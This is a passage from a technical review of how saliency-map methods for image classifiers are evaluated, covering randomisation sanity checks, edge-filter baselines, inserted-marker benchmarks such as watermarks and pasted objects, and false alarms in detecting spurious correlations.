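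3. The gradient multiplies each active filter by its weight in the output layer. These weights are as often negative as positive, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise.
4. Guided backpropagation discards the negative output weights. The remaining copies add up, and the map becomes a picture of the input. Choosing another class changes the output weights but still leaves only positive ones, so the picture stays the same.

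Deconvolution also keeps only positive output weights, but it includes the inactive filters. The average over all filters is zero, so deconvolution produces noise in this simple network. Many networks also contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small window. That value usually comes from an active filter, so deconvolution redraws the image too when the network has max-pooling.

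In step 2, the patch is divided by its length $\|y\|$. Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have about the same length, and the map then approximates the image itself. Without this assumption, the map looks more like the output of an edge filter. Take a row of pixels that steps from 0.2 to 0.8, and filters three pixels wide. Dividing each patch by its length and adding up the overlapping patches gives these scores, up to a constant factor:

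| Pixel value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.73 | 1.39 | 0.99 | 2.22 | 1.85 | 1.73 |

Further from the step, every pixel scores 1.73, whether it is dark or bright. Only the step stands out.

This works only with small filters, because the number of filters needed for a good picture grows with the number of weights in each. Nie and colleagues found that a network with 64 small filters gave a clearer picture than one with 70,000 units that each took the whole image as input.

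Adebayo and colleagues found edges even in plain gradient maps when the network was simple enough. Their example applies a single random 3×3 filter everywhere and adds up the outputs of the ReLU units. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

In a uniform region, the nine units around a pixel are either all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes. Every output weight in this network is +1, so guided backpropagation discards nothing and gives the same map as the gradient. In a larger random network, output weights of both signs turn the gradient map into noise.

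Training changes the maps somewhat, because the first layer of a trained network contains filters that respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out. In VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a photograph when the weights were random, but left out parts of the background when the weights were trained. The trained maps resembled the output of a filter that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour, except that the filter kept more background. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on what the convolutional layers have learned, and the claim that its maps don't change at all is too strong.

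The guided backpropagation map depends very little on the class. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 called it a busby (a fur hat), the gradient map changed a great deal and the guided backpropagation map hardly at all. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a related explanation of why randomising the upper layers barely changes the map, which is that signals passed backwards through a layer align with the input even if that layer's weights are random.

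### How multiplication copies the image

Gradient times input copies the image more directly. To show this, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers in place of a gradient. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially for images whose pixels are mostly zero.

The black background of an MNIST digit always scores zero, while the white strokes usually have nonzero scores. The absolute values of two maps made with unrelated gradients will therefore correlate, because both are usually higher on the strokes than on the background. Their signs will match only by chance, which explains why the signed correlation disappeared. A white tag on an otherwise black image would receive 100% of the attribution, even from a network with random weights.

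### An edge filter finds the marker

A discrete Laplace filter is a simple edge filter that compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

$$L_{ij} = \left|4x_{ij} - x_{i-1,j} - x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j-1} - x_{i,j+1}\right|$$

Suppose the marker is a 4×4-pixel square in a 20×20-pixel image, so the mask covers 4% of the image. The background has the value 0.1 and the marker 0.9, a contrast of 0.8. The marker's four middle pixels equal all their neighbours and score 0. Eight pixels along the sides have one background neighbour each and score 0.8, and the four corner pixels have two each and score 1.6, for a total of 12.8 inside the mask. The 16 background pixels that border the marker's sides also score 0.8 each, which adds 12.8 outside the mask, so the mask share is 50%.

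Suppose we lower the first square's contrast to 0.1 and add a second 4×4 square with a contrast of 0.4 elsewhere in the image. The second square represents the object that the network should recognise, and it adds 32 × 0.4 = 12.8 to the total.

| Image | Inside the mask | Whole image | Mask share | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong marker, plain background | 12.8 | 25.6 | 50% | 12.5 |
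| Faint marker, plain background | 1.6 | 3.2 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Strong marker and object | 12.8 | 38.4 | 33% | 8.3 |
| Faint marker and object | 1.6 | 16.0 | 10% | 2.5 |

On a plain background, contrast doesn't affect the score, because it raises the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Even a barely visible marker scores 12.5 times as high as it would in a random map. Contrast does affect the score when the image contains other edges. Even with no network involved, the faint marker still scores above chance, and the strong marker scores more than three times as high as the faint one.

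A saliency method that behaves like this filter would seem to find strong markers better than faint ones, even if the network ignored both. A researcher might mistake this for evidence that the network relies more on strong markers. Later benchmarks guarded against this mistake by also scoring an edge filter on backdoor triggers, synthetic shapes and watermarks. The filter loses half of its total to the pixels just outside the mask, so a method that fills in the whole marker can still beat it.

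### Yona and Greenfeld's reply

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a trained network and a random one can have similar maps that are both correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the trained network uses the digit and the random network may respond to it too. The same may be true of ImageNet, since most of its photographs show a single centred object.

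They express the objection with a causal graph in which the task affects both the trained network and the test image, and they conclude that the test should average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\right) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The graph doesn't really support calling this confounding, because both maps are of the same image, and fixing the image blocks the path from the task through the image to the map. Whether or not this is confounding, the test is informative only if the trained and random networks should respond to different parts of the image.

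Yona and Greenfeld built three tasks with this property and compared the gradient with guided backpropagation.

- In half of the MNIST images, they deleted half of the digit, and a network learned to tell damaged digits from intact ones. Its guided backpropagation maps of intact digits clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with an accuracy of 0.99. With both methods, the maps highlighted the object that the network needed.
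- They paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label always taken from the first group of classes. A ResNet18 network reached an accuracy of about 0.77. Both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random one.

The second task resembles an inserted-marker test because the digit network has learned to ignore the rectangle, a sharp-edged marker on a black background. A Laplace filter would still highlight the rectangle, but guided backpropagation highlighted the digit, which is good evidence that it is not merely an edge filter. This result also fits the finding that trained convolutional layers determine which patches get through, since a network can learn to discard rectangles in its early layers if they are irrelevant to its task.

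The reply is weaker as a defence of guided backpropagation in general. The evidence is mostly example maps, without similarity scores. The tasks also don't test the method's known insensitivity to the class. The espresso network never needs the baboon for any answer. If a network used a tag to recognise one class and an animal's face to recognise another, guided backpropagation might well show both in the map for either class. Yona and Greenfeld concede that their version of the test may be too weak to separate methods, because a method can pass by showing a clear difference on a few suitable tasks.

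### Similarity scores and noise

The result depends heavily on the similarity measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the test on 565 ImageNet photographs with several networks, including VGG-16. After full randomisation, maps from LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a linear model, still had a HOG correlation of about 0.86 with the original maps but a low rank correlation. Both methods scored regions computed from the photograph, so the outlines stayed the same while the scores changed. In a marker test, such a region could fit a sharp-edged marker almost perfectly before the method had used the network.

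In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into a network for medical images kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity alone can make such maps seem to fail the test, because smooth maps without negative values score high on it even if their peaks lie in different places. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested a method whose maps look like edge maps on 100 photographs. The maps changed substantially after randomisation, with a correlation of 0.278 and an IoU of 0.042, so a map can look like the output of an edge filter and still depend on the network.

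Low similarity doesn't prove that a method is good either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that SSIM contains the covariance between the two maps, which is zero on average for independent noise. A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass.

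Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers still respond more strongly to some parts of the image, and random weights above them are unlikely to cancel that difference. If two groups of units are equally large and one is ten times as active, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer can leave even the output almost unchanged.

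Binder and colleagues support this with a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three under randomisation. Blurring removes edges, so this test may favour methods that trace them. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect a map, and not to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

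Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as expected if noise had helped them. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that this averaging removes explains only about a tenth of the gap.

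Their second repair does without similarity measures. It compares the entropy $\xi$ of the original map $e$ with that of the map $\hat{e}$ for a fully random network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The entropy of a map comes from a histogram of its attributions, and it should rise when the network's weights are randomized. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of the ten methods was consistently best. The histogram doesn't record where the attributions lie, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged. This measure therefore can't detect whether the random network's map still traces the edges of a marker.

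A marker benchmark can test for that by scoring the random network's maps against the marker mask. If a method gives the marker a mask share of 40% for the trained network and 38% for a random one, the 40% is little evidence that the trained network learned to use the marker. The similar scores don't prove that the method is wrong, because the random network may also respond to the marker, as Yona and Greenfeld's objection implies. To find out whether it does, experimenters have to change the marker and check whether the network's output changes.

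## Checking that the model uses the marker in altered photographs

Two benchmarks tried to control what a network uses by assembling each photograph from an object and a background. Yang and Been Kim cut objects out of MS-COCO photographs and pasted them into photographs of scenes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put birds and dogs on new backgrounds. Both teams then removed one part and measured the network's accuracy on the rest. Zhou and colleagues objected that a network can pass this check even when the marker mask is wrong. In their own benchmark, only the marker can help predict the labels, because the original photographs carry no useful information about them.

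### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim used ten kinds of object, such as backpacks and dogs, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene's size and pasted it at a random position. They made 1,000 images of each object-scene combination, 100,000 in all, and trained one ResNet50 network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

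| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The two accuracies near 10% were inevitable because every object appears equally often in every scene, so guessing the scene from the object alone can succeed at most about one time in ten. Neither network lost accuracy when the irrelevant part was removed, which is the informative result. A map for the scene network should therefore give the pasted object little attribution.

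Yang and Kim turned this expectation into three measures:

- The model contrast score is the object's mean attribution in the object network's map minus its mean attribution in the scene network's map, after scaling each map to run from 0 to 1.
- The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the percentage of images in which a region gets less attribution when it shows the object than when it shows the original scene. Random regions score about 50%.
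- The input independence rate uses a dog-shaped patch, which an optimiser adjusts until adding it barely changes the network's output. The rate is the percentage of images in which the patch changes the region's attribution by less than 10%.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast score of the saliency methods. It and the plain gradient did best on the other two measures, but the gradient's contrast score was low, so its rank depends on the measure. In the patch test, most other methods gave the patched region much more attribution in over 80% of the images, although the patch barely affected the output. Yang and Kim suspect that multiplying by the image contributes to this for gradient times input and integrated gradients.

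The contrast score favours smooth maps. Suppose Grad-CAM gives the object a mean attribution of 0.6 for the object network and 0.3 for the scene network. The gradient, whose maps consist of scattered bright points, gives it 0.10 and 0.05. With both methods, the object's attribution for the scene network is half that for the object network, but Grad-CAM's contrast score is 0.30 and the gradient's is 0.05.

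A second experiment avoids this problem. Yang and Kim pasted dogs into all images of bamboo forests and of up to nine other scene classes, and trained a new scene network for each number of classes. They then measured each network's accuracy on bamboo forest images with and without the dog.

| Scene classes with dogs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
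| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Removing the dog lowered the model's accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes had dogs, and by almost nothing when seven or more did. Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM followed this pattern most closely, as measured by a correlation that doesn't depend on the scale of the maps. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in them throughout.

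The first column also shows that a network may not use a marker, even one that identifies the class perfectly. Only bamboo forests had dogs, yet the network still recognised 78% of bamboo forests without one, so the dog wasn't necessary for most images.

### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In the benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, the background was the marker. They cut 5,000 birds and 5,000 dogs out of their photographs and placed all the birds against sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. They then trained a small convolutional network on these images. The network was 97% accurate both on the complete images and on backgrounds without animals, so they concluded that it had learned to use the background.

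They used SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests, to score the maps of 15 methods on 190 images against two masks. The plain mask is 1 on the background and 0 on the animal. The weighted mask is the plain mask multiplied by the method's own map of the same background without the animal.

| Method | Plain mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
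| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can detect reliance on a background. However, VarGrad ranks second-last with the uniformly white background mask and first with the weighted mask. This is likely because squaring makes most of a map nearly black, and the weighted mask is nearly black in the same places because it contains the method's own map.

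The weighted mask therefore mainly tests whether adding an animal disturbs the rest of the map. An edge filter would probably score well on the dog images, since it traces the bamboo the same way with or without a dog. The methods were compared only with random noise, which scored 0.000003, and any map with some resemblance to the image would beat that.

Maps that showed the background didn't reliably help people either. In a related study, 54 participants rated whether networks that identified dog breeds should be sold, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one trained on images whose backgrounds matched the breeds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both networks.

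### Reasons to doubt the masks

The 97% accuracy on backgrounds alone shows that the network could classify the photographs from the background, but the animal may have been enough too. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found high accuracy on animals alone, backgrounds alone and both together, though they don't report the figures. If a network can use either part, a map that highlights the dog may be correct, but scoring it against the plain mask would count it as an error.

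Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to Yang and Kim's benchmark, since a network could recognise bamboo forests by the bamboo even if every one contained a dog. Yang and Kim did test this by removing the dog, but Zhou and colleagues reply that a network may fail on such images simply because they differ from the training images. This objection is weaker when only bamboo forests had dogs in training, because the network also saw plenty of scenes without dogs, and only a bamboo forest without one was new. Part of the 19-point loss may also have occurred because the network had correctly learned that a scene without a dog was less likely to be a bamboo forest.

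Cutting out an object also leaves its outline behind, so a bamboo forest with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. A map that highlights the whole background and leaves the dog dark would get a perfect score on the plain mask, but the network might be recognising the dog by the outline where the background stops.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this problem in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the shape and position of the removed area, and $x'$ the image after some filling has replaced the removed pixels. Then

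$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how well a newly trained classifier can do on the altered images. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, the second is the information in the hole, and the third is the part of the hole's information that the altered image doesn't show. Suppose an object is on the left in one class and on the right in the other, on an otherwise empty background. Removing the object and painting the hole a colour that appears nowhere else gives $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, so the classifier can reach 100% accuracy even though every pixel of the object is gone.

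*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) likewise treats the shape of an object's mask as a useful signal, and uses broken-up masks as a control because their shape should reveal little. Rong and colleagues instead fill the masked area with noisy estimates of the missing pixels to make its outline hard to see. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* still used this method in 2026.

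### Labels that the photographs can't predict

Zhou and colleagues avoid cutting anything out. For a task with two classes, they keep each photograph's label with probability $r$ and swap it otherwise, and only then insert the marker according to the new label. A network that ignores the marker can at best recognise the original class every time. Its answer then matches the new label with probability $r$, or with probability $1-r$ if it always gives the opposite answer. Its expected accuracy therefore can't exceed

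$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

With more than two classes, each entry $R_{ij}$ of a matrix $R$ is the probability of changing label $i$ to label $j$, and the ceiling is the largest entry of $R$.

When $r = 0.5$, the new labels are as random as coin tosses, so the original photograph's content can't help predict them. If the marker appears in every positive image and no negative one, a network with 95% test accuracy gives the answer that matches the marker's presence or absence in 95% of the test images.

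Luck can't plausibly explain such a result. The test sets contain 100 images of each of two species, so 95% means 190 correct answers out of 200. For a network that ignores the marker, the probability of doing at least that well is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n} 0.5^{200} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44}$$

The guarantee is weaker when the ceiling is close to the observed accuracy. With $r = 0.9$, a network that recognised every bird and ignored the marker would get 180 answers right on average, and would get at least 190 right by chance about 0.8% of the time.

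This check uses test images made by the same process as the training images, so it needs no images with holes or grey backgrounds. This answers the objections about unfamiliar images and outlines.

The marker mask again covers every pixel that a marker could occupy in any class. Zhou and colleagues call it the joint effective region. If $q(m_l, x)$ is photograph $x$ after alteration $m_l$, and $i$ runs over the pixels, the region is

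$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \{\, i : [q(m_l, x)]_i \neq x_i \,\}$$

If a watermark can appear anywhere in a rectangle, the mask is the whole rectangle, even for images without the watermark. This definition becomes useless if the marker can appear anywhere in the image. For Yang and Kim's dogs, the mask would cover nearly the whole scene, so every map would have a mask share near 100%.

### Five alterations of bird photographs

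Zhou and colleagues chose birds that are hard to tell apart, so that high accuracy would suggest the model was using the marker. They trained a ResNet-34 on an existing bird dataset, picked the four pairs of species that it confused most, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each from Flickr. They report that, in a test on the new photographs, ResNet-34 recognised only 40 of 100 fish crows and labelled 37 of the 100 as common ravens.

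They altered the photographs in five ways and gave each alteration five levels of visibility.

| Alteration | Region | Levels of visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Standard deviation of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Lower brightness | A central circle, darkest in the middle | Brightness lower by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Shifted hue | A stripe | Hue shift of 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
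| Noise | A stripe | A random colour for 2% to 10% of pixels |
| Watermark | A rectangle, with the text at a random position inside it | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

For the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with a random alteration. They set $r = 0.5$ and altered only the positive images. Of the networks, 70% exceeded 95% test accuracy, and the researchers scored the maps that the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP produced for those networks. Since the labels couldn't be predicted from the original photographs, they expected a mask share near 100%.

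None of the methods consistently came close to a perfect score. SHAP did best, with an average mask share of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. Its relative importance was 0.69 / 0.40, or about 1.7. A random map would score 1 and a perfect map 2.5, so SHAP was about halfway between them, and its score depended heavily on the alteration. SHAP's mask share for watermarks was the only one that rose steadily with accuracy during training.

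The average hides a possible confound, the position of the regions. Photographers often put the bird in the middle, so a method that always highlights birds would do well when the region is a central circle and badly when it is everything outside that circle. Maps from a network trained on unaltered bird photographs would have shown how much of the mask share comes from position, but Zhou and colleagues compared their results only with a random map.

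### When the marker is absent

Zhou and colleagues found that the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. They suggest that the network checks for the watermark and predicts "negative" by default if it detects none. For a method such as LIME, the difference also has a mechanical cause, because hiding part of a photograph can remove a watermark but can't create one.

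In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that standard maps in general share this weakness. They define a unit as encoding a feature's absence if adding the feature lowers the unit's activation. For example, a network might recognise an Irish setter partly because the image lacks another breed's snout. A map can't highlight that snout, because it can only highlight what is in the photograph.

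Their remedy is to compute the map for one class on images of other classes. In a map for "Irish setter" on a photograph of a spaniel, the spaniel's snout should get negative attribution because it is evidence against that class. This adds little to a watermark test with two classes. If the network has a single output, the negative-class map for a watermarked image is the positive-class map with its signs reversed, and both have the same mask share because that measure ignores signs.

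SHAP may have an advantage when the marker is absent because of the reference images it uses. Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP, which measures change from other images, much like expected gradients. Their references were all the test images, about half of which carried the alteration. An empty rectangle could therefore get some attribution because it differs from rectangles that contain a watermark.

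### When the bird is informative too

Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ in steps from 0.5 to 1 across another 120 networks, all of which exceeded 95% accuracy. At $r = 1$ the labels are the originals, so the bird and the marker both identify the class, as the animal and the background did in the benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues.

They then use Shapley values to decide how much attribution the marker deserves. The players are the pixels inside the region and the pixels outside it, and the payoff is accuracy above the 50% that guessing gives. If the network is perfect and $a$ is the accuracy available from the pixels outside the region, the pixels inside add 0.5 if they join first and $1 - a$ if they join second, an average of $(1.5 - a)/2$. The pixels outside add $a - 0.5$ if they join first and nothing if they join second, an average of $(a - 0.5)/2$. The two averages sum to 0.5, so the region's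 share of the credit is $1.5 - a$. Since $a$ is at most $r$, this share is at least $1.5 - r$, which is 100% when $r = 0.5$, 70% when $r = 0.8$ and 50% when $r = 1$.

For watermarks, SHAP's mask share fell clearly as $r$ rose. The gradient stayed within the predicted range only for images with the watermark. Neither method showed this pattern for the other alterations.

The range is questionable for high values of $r$. Zhou and colleagues define the accuracy available from the region so that it equals the network's full accuracy whenever the marker identifies the class, even if the network ignores the marker. They acknowledge that this is somewhat counterintuitive. At $r = 1$, the range would require half of the credit to go to the marker even for a network that looked only at the bird, so a correct map of that network would fail. The results for $r = 0.5$ don't have this problem.

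### Larger watermarks in the same rectangle

The visibility test used another 100 networks, 20 for each alteration. Zhou and colleagues divided them into groups of five that shared an alteration and region but differed in visibility. With $r = 0.5$, a good method should find the region at every visibility level if the network uses it. SHAP's mask share for watermarks rose consistently with visibility, but no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend.

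The mask needs to stay constant because a larger mask raises the mask share of even a random map. When the font grows from 7 to 15 pixels, the text's area grows by a factor of about $(15/7)^2 = 4.6$. If the mask contained only the text, a random map's mask share would grow by the same factor. A fixed rectangle keeps that share the same at every font size.

This control removes the effect of the mask's size but not that of the text inside it. Letters twice as large have outlines about twice as long, so a larger share of an edge filter's output would also fall inside the rectangle. GradientSHAP multiplies gradients by the input's differences from the reference images, and larger letters change more pixels. The rise in its mask share may therefore be due more to the number of altered pixels than to any change in what the network uses. Scoring an edge filter at the same five font sizes would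 help to separate these explanations.

Failing to find faint markers would be serious in practice. People can often spot a large watermark themselves, so they need a saliency map most for artefacts they would otherwise miss.

The watermark consists of "IMG" in white followed by four random digits in black, so a map that showed only the letters would have two possible explanations. The network might have ignored the digits, since the letters are the same in every watermark and are enough to identify the class. Or the method might have trouble with black pixels, as integrated gradients does with a black reference. A single mask share for the whole rectangle can't distinguish these explanations. Using all-white text in some runs and all-black text in others would have distinguished them.

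### Which pixels the network used

High accuracy at $r = 0.5$ shows that the network used information from the region, but not which pixels carried it. Suppose the rectangle covers 20% of the image and the text 2%. A map that puts all its attribution on the text has a mask share of 100%, and so does a map that puts it all on grass elsewhere in the rectangle. Experimenters could also score the text's own pixels in images with a watermark, but images without a watermark have no such pixels.

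A mask share below 100% isn't always an error. Zhou and colleagues state that pixels outside the region can't contribute to the high accuracy, but this overlooks suppressors, which are pixels that carry no information about the label on their own but help the model interpret the pixels that do. For example, if the central circle of a photograph may have been darkened by 0.2, the surroundings show only how bright the day was, but the model can use that brightness to judge whether the circle was darkened.

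| Alteration | Surroundings | Centre | Surroundings − centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

As in the earlier haze example, only the difference between the two parts always identifies the class. If each part is one pixel, the mask share of the gradient map is 50%, even though the map correctly shows how the network works. Real networks may well make such comparisons for brightness, hue and blur. They have less need to do so for a watermark, because its letters are recognisable on almost any background.

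The design also can't reveal false alarms, because it scores only networks that use the marker. Researchers can set a network's weights by hand, as in *AttributionLab* (2023), to know exactly which pixels it uses, but this requires synthetic images and much simpler networks.

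## False alarms from tags, stripes and blur

A saliency method gives a false alarm when its map highlights a marker that the network ignores. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps from networks that relied on a marker with maps from networks that had never learned to use it. In several tests, both sets of maps matched the marker mask about equally well.

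### Paired networks

The experiments used X-rays of children's hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To make a network rely on a marker, Adebayo and colleagues altered the training images of a single class in one of three ways:

- The tag is a piece of text such as "MGH", in the style of a hospital label.
- The stripe is a pair of vertical stripes.
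- The blur softens the background of the image.

For the hand X-rays, the altered class was pre-puberty. The networks were a small six-layer model and a ResNet-50, and the reported scores are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

To check what each network had learned, the researchers added the marker to images that the network did not already assign to the altered class $j$. They then counted how often the answer changed to $j$. If $x$ is the original image, $x^+$ the same image with the marker, and $f$ gives the predicted class, this "spurious score" is

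$$P\left[f(x^+) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\right]$$

A network counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three markers and every class.

Four measures then compare the maps. Let $E_r$ be a map from a reliant network, $E_n$ a map from a normal one, $W$ the marker mask, and $S$ the similarity index SSIM.

| Measure | Formula | Desirable value |
|---|---|---|
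| Detection of a known signal (K-SSD) | $S(E_r(x^+), W)$ | High |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | $S(E_r(x), E_n(x))$ | Low |
| False alarm (FAM) | $S(E_n(x^+), E_r(x^+))$ | Low |
| False alarm against the mask (FAM-GT) | $S(E_n(x^+), W)$ | Low |

FAM can be high even without a false alarm, because both networks may use the bones of the hand and both maps may show them. FAM-GT tests for false alarms more directly because it compares the normal network's map with the marker itself.

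### Results for the tag

The next table gives K-SSD for the reliant networks and FAM-GT for the normal ones. Both compare a map of a tagged image with the same mask.

| Method | Hands, reliant | Hands, normal | Knees, reliant | Knees, normal | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
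| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation had the best detection score and the worst false-alarm score in all three datasets. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network did not use the tag than when it relied on it. The largest gap between reliant and normal networks was only 0.21, for integrated gradients on hands.

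If a benchmark tested only networks that rely on the marker, it would yield only the 0.81, 0.76 and 0.88. The marker would always be the right answer, so a method that highlights any conspicuous object would get a perfect score.

The missing half matters to anyone who uses a map to inspect a network. Suppose one network in five relies on a tag. Method A highlights the tag for 90% of the reliant networks and 60% of the others, and method B for 70% and 10%. When a tag lights up, the probability that the network relies on it is

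$$\text{A: } \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = 27\% \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 64\%$$

A benchmark of reliant networks would rank A above B, although A's alarms are usually wrong.

The tag results don't clearly show such a reversal. Guided backpropagation still has the largest gap between reliant and normal networks on knees and dogs, and is within 0.01 of the largest on hands. But the control shows that a high detection score is much weaker evidence about any of these methods than it seems.

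### A blank map scores well

These numbers are hard to interpret because SSIM is also higher when the map is black where the mask is black. If a tag covers 2% of the image, an all-black map matches the mask on the other 98% and scores close to 0.98. A FAM-GT of 0.56 therefore doesn't prove that the map highlights the tag.

The missing comparison would score the normal network's map of the untagged image against the same mask. If the gradient scored 0.55 without the tag and 0.56 with it, there would be almost no false alarm, but if it scored 0.20 without the tag, the false alarm would be serious.

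In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used invented maps to demonstrate the problem. Their ideal method put all its attribution on the stripe for a network that relied on the stripe, and all of it on the object for a normal network. FAM should be low for two such different maps, but it was 0.990, compared with 0.996 for maps of pure noise.

Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, measured less than 0.00023 for two random images. The scale of the maps could account for this, because SSIM contains small constants that prevent division by zero. For two unrelated noise maps with the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it is roughly

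$$\frac{c}{2\sigma^2 + c}$$

With the usual constant $c = 0.0009$ for pixel values from 0 to 1, this gives 0.01 when $\sigma = 0.2$ and 0.998 when $\sigma = 0.001$. Two faint maps therefore score as nearly identical whatever they contain. Mask share would avoid this because it doesn't change when a whole map is multiplied by a constant.

### Visible markers and blur

Adebayo and colleagues report that the stripe gave results similar to the tag's, but the blur did not. K-SSD ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across methods and datasets for the tag, and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. Guided backpropagation on hands scored 0.81 with the tag and 0.13 with the blur. They conclude that the methods can reveal a visible marker that the user already suspects, but not a blurred background.

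The tag and the blurred background differ in more than visibility. The mask for a blurred background is large and white, so a blank map would score about 0.30 if the background covered 70% of the image. A method that draws mostly dark maps would therefore score well on the tag and badly on the blur, even if it found both equally well. Blurring also removes edges, so a method that traces edges has less to draw in the region where the mask marks attribution as correct.

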